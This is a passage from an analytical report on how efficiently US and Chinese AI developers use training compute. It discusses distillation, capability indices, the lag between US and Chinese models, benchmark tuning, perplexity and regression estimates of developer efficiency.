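The right-hand column may be closer to the truth. In coding work, the customer's software repeatedly sends the model the same files and earlier messages, so much of a 10,000-token exchange may be text the teacher did not write. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also loosely suggests about 1,000 tokens per exchange.

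These amounts are small compared with pre-training. 100 billion tokens is 0.3 per cent of what MiniMax used to pre-train M2. But a small amount of the right text can have a large effect in post-training. DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models with only about 4 billion tokens, and Lambert thought 100 billion could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

DeepSeek's alleged total is less than those 4 billion tokens, even assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. Distillation from Claude on that scale is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's efficiency, though the count leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI and Google.

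### How much distillation helps

The best-documented case involves only Chinese models. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and tested them on GPQA and on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems. In one note, Epoch AI describes the fine-tuning as distillation on probabilities. In another, it counts 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, which suggests the models were trained on generated text instead.

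| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the student models reached scores that would otherwise have taken hundreds of times as much pre-training compute, or more. On GPQA, their scores would have taken only several times as much. GPQA depends more on knowledge of science, which a small model has less room to store. The smallest student's MATH score was 86 per cent of R1's, but its 33.8 per cent on GPQA is not much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

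Measuring efficiency on MATH alone would show an enormous gain, so Epoch AI looked for cases where the student model kept most of its abilities across many subjects. It found two rough examples.

Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which takes about a sixth of the compute for models of equal size. Distillation was only one part of the Allen Institute's method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in compute.

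The other is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on factual recall, and a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take less compute to train.

From this evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because a model that reasons well in many settings usually has to learn from its own attempts. None of these cases measures what a Chinese developer gained from a closed US model. That gain could be smaller than the examples suggest, since the developer could have used R1 or another open model as the teacher instead.

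### Three ways to charge for the teacher

An efficiency estimate for a student model can leave out the teacher's compute, include the compute used to generate the training text, or include a share of the compute used to train the teacher. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student is a good test case because outsiders know both its size and its teacher's.

If Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion version, that took:

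6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of R1's text added 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02 per cent. Generating the text took only forward passes through R1:

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Even if DeepSeek discarded nine answers for each one it kept, generating them all took less than 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training the student model.

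Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that equally among the four Qwen students would add about 10²⁴ FLOP to each one's total. The last column compares the student with a hypothetical US model that reached the same score with 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Charge for the teacher (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
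| Charge for generating the text | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| Charge a quarter of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |
| Charge all of the teacher's training | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |

The compute estimate is the same, to any useful precision, whether it leaves out the teacher model entirely or includes the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Only adding a share of the compute used to train the teacher changes the estimate noticeably, and there is no obvious way to choose that share.

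The choice matters far more when the teacher is a large closed model. Suppose MiniMax trained a model of M2's size on 100 billion tokens generated by a US model with 200 billion active parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Both US figures are invented. M2's pre-training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including attention and the other corrections.

- Generating the text would take 4 × 10²² FLOP and add 1.5 per cent to that.
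- If the teacher wrote 100 trillion tokens for all its customers, MiniMax's share would be 0.1 per cent of the teacher's training, which adds 4 per cent.
- Charging what the text would cost at 15 dollars per million tokens gives 1.5 million dollars. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, that would buy about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which adds 36 per cent.
- Charging all of the teacher's training makes the total about 40 times as large.

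The agencies didn't say which of these they meant by the "true cost" of DeepSeek's data. At 15 dollars per million tokens, the 1.5 billion tokens that DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude would cost about 22,500 dollars, or 0.4 per cent of the published 5.6 million. On this point, the published cost is seriously misleading only if DeepSeek took far more from other companies, or if the figure should include part of the cost of training the teacher models.

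It is hard to justify counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward the student when the teacher's owner built it to sell to millions of customers, because the owner would have used that compute anyway. This reasoning doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V4's specialist models, which DeepSeek trained only to make V4.

It is more useful to ask how much compute the student would have needed without the teacher. If distillation cut a developer's compute by a factor g, then:

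ratio without distillation = measured ratio × (g for the US developer / g for the Chinese developer)

In the earlier example of models A and B, the measured ratio was 5. If distillation saved the Chinese developer a factor of 3 in compute and the US developer nothing, removing its effect lowers the ratio to 1.7. This adjusted ratio is useful for comparing the developers' methods, but the measured 5 is the right figure for estimating how much compute a Chinese company needs in practice while it can still get US models' outputs.

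### Distillation by US developers

The US developer's g is probably not 1 either. Frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic says in the same post where it accuses the Chinese developers. Meta trained Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so they could learn from its outputs on all of their training data. A company buying access from outside would find this very hard to copy.

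If the US developer halved the compute it needed by distilling from its own larger model, the ratio in the example would be 3.3 instead of 1.7. Correcting only the Chinese models for distillation would therefore understate Chinese developers' efficiency. Outsiders seldom know whether a closed US flagship was distilled from a larger model.

US developers can also learn from Chinese models, and in one way more easily, because anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, run the model and read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. The Chinese commerce ministry said US companies had disclosed doing this, but didn't name them. Epoch AI says it has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on data from DeepSeek's, but offers no evidence.

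One possible way to check whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs is to compare the words and phrases that each overuses. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give such results. The web now contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up another's phrasing from ordinary pre-training data, even if its developer didn't intend it.

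## Measuring capability on a common scale

An efficiency ratio requires a capability score for each model, and no single benchmark can adequately compare models released three years apart. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 by answering correctly. The test is therefore of little use for comparing current models. Harder tests can't separate the older models, which all score close to zero.

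Published questions also spread across the web and get into training data, so newer models may have seen the answers. Developers can also train models on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Different developers focus on different tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that recent Claude models do better than their other results predict on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

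### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope α_b sets how quickly predicted scores rise with ability. The function σ keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent and flattens near both ends, as real benchmark scores do.

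Suppose that two models have abilities of 150 and 140, and that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1.

| | Model at 150 | Model at 140 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark (difficulty 145) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Easy benchmark (difficulty 110) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 actual scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A computer adjusted all the estimates together until the predicted scores fitted the actual ones as closely as possible. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks show which is harder. The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

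The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch appears to have fixed its public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper they score 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5 is 15 per cent ahead on one scale and 46 per cent ahead on the other, so differences between index scores are meaningful in points but not in percentages. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives Epoch's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year, which makes one point worth about three weeks of frontier progress.

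The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. The predictions are still fairly accurate, accounting for about 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for nearly every score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2, a width equal to about four and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Older models have much wider intervals. Llama 3.1-405B scores 127.7, with an interval from 114.7 to 131.0. It is also one of the few large US models with reliable compute figures, so the comparisons with the best compute data often rely on the least precise capability scores.

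### The lag in months

On Epoch's index, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. That average uses scores through December 2025, and the table shows some individual lags calculated from them.

| US model | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 125.8 | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 125.5 | 14 months |
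| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 130.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.3 | 7 months |
| o1-mini (Sep 2024) | 136.4 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 139.3 | 4 months |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | 142.3 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | 145.3 | 7 months |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | 146.8 | none by December 2025 | – | over 8 months |

Small differences in score can change an individual lag by months. DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 here although it scored 0.3 points less. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.7 points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024, and counting that as a match would cut the lag from seven months to three. Both differences are far smaller than the confidence intervals, so an average over many models is more reliable than any single lag.

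The lag also depends on how fast the US frontier is moving. Epoch found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A Chinese model 5 points behind would lag by under four months at the recent pace and by about seven months at the earlier one.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a similar method but fits it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its April 2026 estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with cyber security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics weighted equally. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

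CAISI had also found Chinese models behind US models in 2025, DeepSeek's in September and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, although it rated Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release. CAISI (2026) rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and GLM-5.2 was out by June 2026, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

### Why a 2.7 per cent gap can be several months

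Stanford's AI Index reports a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best US and Chinese models, which is still consistent with a lag of seven or eight months.

In the invented example above, the two models are 10 points apart, which is about seven months at the frontier's pace, but they differ by only 3 points on the easy benchmark. The same happens with real models. On the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on average, because both had nearly full marks.

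Percentages are also misleading for ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, because those ratings start from an arbitrary base. Models rated 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7 per cent apart. If the organisers subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8.7 per cent, although voters would still prefer the stronger model about 56 per cent of the time. Even a small gap in voter preference can take months to close when the whole field is improving quickly.

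Differences in ability are most useful for estimating efficiency when they are measured on a scale where a point means about the same thing at every level. Converting a percentage gap into compute requires knowing which test or rating it came from.

### Kimi K3 as a test case

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios reported that America's commanding lead was gone. Whether that was true depended on the measure used. The table draws on *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), and Axios for the arena results.

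| Measure | Result for Kimi K3 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 | little or none |
| Arena votes, front-end coding | ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Arena votes, text | ahead of Opus 4.8 | under two months |
| Artificial Analysis index | third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch's method, applied by scaling01 | 155.5 (153.9–158.2) | 4.4–5.3 months |
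| Government cyber tests | far behind the best US models | not estimated |

Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks itself, and 24 of them test either vision or agentic work, in which the model uses tools to complete a task in many steps. According to scaling01, an independent writer, none of the 35 covers long texts, cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics. Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, which for front-end coding means the web page that looks and works better. K3 may really be the best model for front-end coding.

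Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives 58 per cent of its index to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which are also K3's strengths. To see how much this matters, scaling01 worked out the usual relationship between this index and Epoch's ECI, and used it to predict an ECI of 158.3 for K3. The score calculated directly from K3's benchmark results was nearly 3 points lower, a difference of about two months of progress. One reason was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

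The estimate of 155.5 is the best single figure for K3's overall ability, but it is preliminary and some of the scores behind it came from Moonshot. It places K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing trend lines for the two countries gives about six months. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had used K3, as saying that it matched the best public models of early 2026 in agentic coding. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but his judgement fits the index.

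The government tests showed the largest gap. In one, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. In the other, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading US models gained full control in 20 cases on average and K3 in none. These results cover one specialised field, cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the US models, so the tests compare the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

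### The standing in December 2026

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in October, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That makes it a good candidate for the best Chinese model, but a ranking of open-weight models doesn't measure its distance from the US frontier.

US frontier models have improved a lot since July. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index: 169.9 for Fable 5, 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 179.4 for Fable 5.2. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3.

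K3's 155.5 can't be meaningfully subtracted from these numbers because Anthropic's and Epoch's indices diverge for newer models. They agree closely for older models such as o1 (142.5 on Anthropic's and 142.3 on Epoch's), but Anthropic's score for Fable 5 is about 10 points higher than Epoch's 160. Fable 5.2 scores 9.5 points above Fable 5 on Anthropic's index. The equivalent gap on Epoch's index would be perhaps 6 points if the scales kept diverging as they did between o3 and Fable 5, or the full 9.5 if they moved together from there. Fable 5.2 would then score between 166 and 170 on Epoch's index.

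On scaling01's trend line for Moonshot, K3.1 Pro would score about 159 in late October. On those figures, the best Chinese model is 7 to 11 points behind the best US one, or five to eight months at the frontier's rate of improvement. This is an extrapolation from July, but it suggests that K3 did not end the lag that Epoch and CAISI had measured.

All of these lags compare released models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. If Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than US developers do, the lag between the best models each side has built is longer than the published lag.

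### Compute spent on the answer

A reasoning model can score higher by writing a longer answer. This uses more inference compute, which training compute doesn't include, so a model that writes longer answers looks more efficiently trained.

The effect can be large. Moonshot built Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking on the same base model, but they score 140.4 and 145.1 on Epoch's index. That difference equals more than three months of frontier progress, and extra reinforcement learning and longer answers both contributed to it. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is even more misleading. DeepSeek-R1 scores 2 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the training compute, but GPT-4.5 doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers.

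Epoch AI's index does not adjust for how much a model reasons, and it lists the same score for GPT-5.1 whether the model reasons at length or not at all. CAISI instead gives every model the same software tools and limits how much text each may use, for example to 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI notes that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of the limit.

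Models can use different amounts of compute for the same number of tokens. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, a million tokens take 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with Kimi K3 and 1.0 × 10¹⁷ with DeepSeek V4 Pro, excluding attention. Artificial Analysis reports the average cost per task, which depends on the length of the answer and the price per token. K3 costs $0.94 per task, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Opus 4.8 $1.80. K3's price per token is low, but Ball called it "very token hungry", and its cost per task is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because prices include margins, cost per task is only a rough guide to compute.

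The simplest precaution is to compare reasoning models only with other reasoning models, all at their highest settings. This removes most of the distortion if the Chinese and US models write answers of similar length and cost.

### Tuning to public benchmarks

If Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests more than US developers do, public scores will overstate the efficiency of Chinese models. Evaluators check for this with held-out tests, whose questions the developers have not seen.

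CAISI's results for V4 Pro show a striking split. On SWE-Bench Verified, two science tests and three mathematics competitions, the model was 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on average. On the other three tests it was 35 points behind:

- 46 per cent against 79 on ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen
- 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language
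- 32 per cent against 71 on a set of hard cyber security challenges, although CAISI tested V4 Pro on only some of these and estimated the rest.

V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but like an eight-month-old one on CAISI's. CAISI settled on its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

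Tuning is only one possible explanation for the split. The first six tests are also mostly easier, and strong models get similar scores near the top of an easy test whether or not anyone tuned them. GPT-5.4 mini, which is slightly weaker than V4 Pro overall, also does well on the first six tests and badly on PortBench and the cyber challenges. Much of the split therefore comes from the tests themselves, and V4 Pro's results don't prove that DeepSeek tuned to public benchmarks more than OpenAI did.

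Epoch's index combines dozens of benchmarks, which makes it harder for a developer to raise its score much by tuning for one of them. But a developer that tunes for most of the popular ones will still get a score that is too high.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens of −ln q(t), the loss described earlier for training on text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

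In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November for using perplexity to compare developers. He published OpenAI's figures, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures were measured on the company's internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability, with perplexity as the suggested measure, according to The Next Web.

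Perplexity has advantages for measuring efficiency. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a model can't improve it by writing longer answers. It also fits the available compute figures, because most estimates for Chinese models cover only pre-training. Perplexity measures what pre-training achieved, whereas an index score also reflects post-training.

That is also its main weakness. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and several objections. The strongest used OpenAI's data:

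| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is much less capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the minimum capability to expect from it, but not the maximum.

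Kaplan also argued that developers could easily evade a limit based on loss. For example, they could change how training ends so that the loss looks worse but the finished product is just as good. If developers were competing on efficiency, they would instead be tempted to make the loss look better, perhaps by training on text that resembles the test.

Ivanov measured how much of the improvement in capability isn't reflected in perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He could do this because anyone can download such models and run them on a text of their choice. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. The rest came with better prediction of text. He cautioned that the result might not hold for closed models.

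Comparing developers' published figures is harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The second has the higher loss per token but the lower total, 480 against 500, so it predicts the passage better. Dividing the total by the number of characters corrects for the difference in tokens, as long as both models read the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic used different private texts, so their figures show how each company has progressed but not which is ahead, and outsiders can't place a Chinese model on either curve.

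Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less (机器之心 reported both his statement and Kaplan's). The middle estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a 2026 US flagship is therefore at least five times too high for most Claude models. An efficiency ratio that used this estimate for one of those models would be too high by the same factor.

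## Turning scores and compute into an efficiency ratio

Dividing a model's score by its training compute does not give a meaningful measure of efficiency, because the zero point of a capability index is arbitrary. In the earlier example, model A scores 60 with 10²⁶ FLOP and model B scores 55 with 2 × 10²⁵. A gets 6 points per 10²⁵ FLOP and B gets 27.5, so B looks 4.6 times as efficient. Subtracting 54 from every score would not change how capable the models are, but A would then get 0.6 points per 10²⁵ FLOP and B would get 0.5, so A would look more efficient.

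Dividing score by compute also penalises large models. If B's developer used the same methods with twice the compute and B scored 60, its points per 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from 27.5 to 15.

### Comparing developers at equal capability

An efficiency ratio compares the compute that two developers need for the same score. Over a fairly wide range, each doubling of compute seems to add about the same number of points, so analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

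S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and a is higher for a more efficient developer. If two developers have the same b, their lines are parallel, and the horizontal distance between the lines gives the efficiency ratio. For one US model and one Chinese model:

ratio = (C_US / C_CN) × 10^((S_CN − S_US) / b)

In the example, each doubling adds 5 points, so b is 16.6 and the ratio is 5 × 10^(−5/16.6) = 2.5, as before.

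The slope has no effect when the scores are equal, but its effect grows as the gap between them widens. The ratio for A and B would be 1.6 if a doubling added 3 points and 3.2 if it added 8.

For Epoch AI's index, Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three four-model families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods and data within a family, so differences in score come mostly from compute. After conversion to Epoch's public scale, the estimates are about 2.0 points per doubling of compute for the Llama 3.1 family, 3.3 for the Llama 2 family and 2.8 on average. At these slopes, a Chinese model 5 points behind a US one would need between 2.9 and 5.7 times its own compute to catch up.

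### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues fitted one slope to all 809 models in their data and estimated the developers' efficiency at the same time. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models used to answer questions.

Percentages flatten out near 0 and 100, so they converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 90 per cent becomes 2.2. They then fitted this equation:

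log-odds = constant + s × log₁₀(C) + p + d + e

- s is the slope, the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
- p is the effect of the release period, shared by every model released in it. There are three periods.
- d is the effect of the developer, which the paper calls its "secret sauce".
- e is whatever is left over for the individual model.

To turn a developer's effect into a compute multiplier, suppose that it trains a model with compute C. A developer with no such effect would need M times as much compute to get the same score:

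s × log₁₀(M × C) = s × log₁₀(C) + d

Since log₁₀(M × C) is log₁₀(M) + log₁₀(C), this leaves s × log₁₀(M) = d, and so:

M = 10^(d / s)

To compare two developers, replace d with the difference between their effects.

Across all 809 models, the slope is 0.789, so ten times the compute lifts a model from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The period effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to October 2022 to September 2023. Shared progress between the two periods is therefore equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute.

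The paper attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, the top models of the first and last periods, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and the change of developer for 0.3, while effects specific to each model lowered the log-odds by 1.3. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The top models differ greatly in compute, whereas many of the others were trained with similar amounts and differ in how well their developers used it.

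### DeepSeek, Qwen and the US developers

The table converts the paper's developer effects into multipliers relative to a group of small developers. The ranges extend about two standard errors either side of each effect, which should cover the true value 95 per cent of the time, but they don't account for uncertainty in the slope.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
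| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6–8.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 | 2.3–22 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 2.0–19 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10.5 | 0.2–550 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 | 37–99 |

These figures don't show a Chinese advantage. DeepSeek has the lowest multiplier in the table, and the ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic are so wide that they provide almost no information. Microsoft's very high multiplier is probably due largely to its small Phi models, which it trained heavily on text generated by other models. The regression can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of better training methods.

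Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on 122 models from major developers, and then on the half of those with the most compute. The order of the developers changes:

| Comparison | All 809 models | Major developers (122) | Large models only (61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and DeepSeek | Qwen 3.1 times as efficient | Qwen 2.4 times | DeepSeek 5.7 times |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | OpenAI 4.6 times | OpenAI 1.9 times | OpenAI 4.2 times |
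| OpenAI and Qwen | OpenAI 1.5 times | Qwen 1.3 times | OpenAI 24 times |

For large models, DeepSeek's effect is 2.434, Qwen's is 2.080 and the slope is 0.467, so DeepSeek is 10^(0.354/0.467), or 5.7, times as compute-efficient as Qwen. OpenAI's effect is 2.726, so it is 10^(0.292/0.467), or 4.2, times as compute-efficient as DeepSeek.

The large-model column is the most relevant to frontier models, but it is very uncertain. If the errors in the developers' effects are independent, the 95 per cent range for OpenAI against DeepSeek runs from DeepSeek being 11 times as efficient to OpenAI being 200 times as efficient. In the other comparison, DeepSeek is between 0.7 and 46 times as efficient as Qwen. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because all the effects share a baseline, so part of their error cancels out. The paper doesn't report the figures needed to calculate how much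 narrower.

The baseline in this column appears to be Nvidia. Taken literally, the effects make DeepSeek about 160,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, whereas in the full sample Nvidia is 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek. Comparisons between the other developers don't depend on which one is the baseline, but this reversal suggests that a few unusual models can change the estimates a lot.

### Wrong compute figures in the data

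The paper lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the formula 6ND when N is the number of total parameters instead of active parameters. This seems to overstate V3's compute by a factor of 18, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

The effect on DeepSeek's multiplier depends on how many of its models have the same error. If half of its large models do, and the slope stays the same, correcting them would raise its multiplier by a factor of the square root of 18, or about 4.2, which would cancel OpenAI's lead. If all of them do, DeepSeek would be about four times as efficient as OpenAI. The correction would also widen DeepSeek's lead over Qwen among large models, since the largest Qwen models in the period with published parameter counts are dense and can't have this error.

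OpenAI's multiplier is probably too low as well, because the paper's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is about ten times Epoch AI's. One of the criteria Mertens and colleagues used to choose their main developers was having more than three models in the data, but they made exceptions for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so each of these seems to have at most three. If OpenAI has three, using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 would roughly double its multiplier. With both companies' figures corrected, the ratio could favour either one.

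The corrections also affect the finding that compute drives progress at the frontier. With Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 and the same slope, extra compute accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds since Llama 2-70B, so the finding still holds. But in the rerun without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, DeepSeek-V3 is the top model, and Mertens and colleagues attribute a rise of 1.5 to compute. V3 actually used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, which accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. For the best open-weight models of that period, better methods seem to have mattered more than compute.

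### Correcting for release date

A fair comparison also has to allow for release dates, because methods improve across the whole field. The regression does this through its period effects. When comparing two individual models, the correction has to be made separately:

corrected ratio = measured ratio / g^(months / 12)

Here g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and the months are those between the US release and the Chinese one.

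Ho and colleagues estimated g by measuring how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra compute would explain. They then used the Llama slopes to convert that improvement into compute. The annual saving in compute is a factor of 4 with the Llama 2 slope, 5 with the original LLaMA slope and 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Their central estimate is 6. They were suspicious of the 20-fold figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

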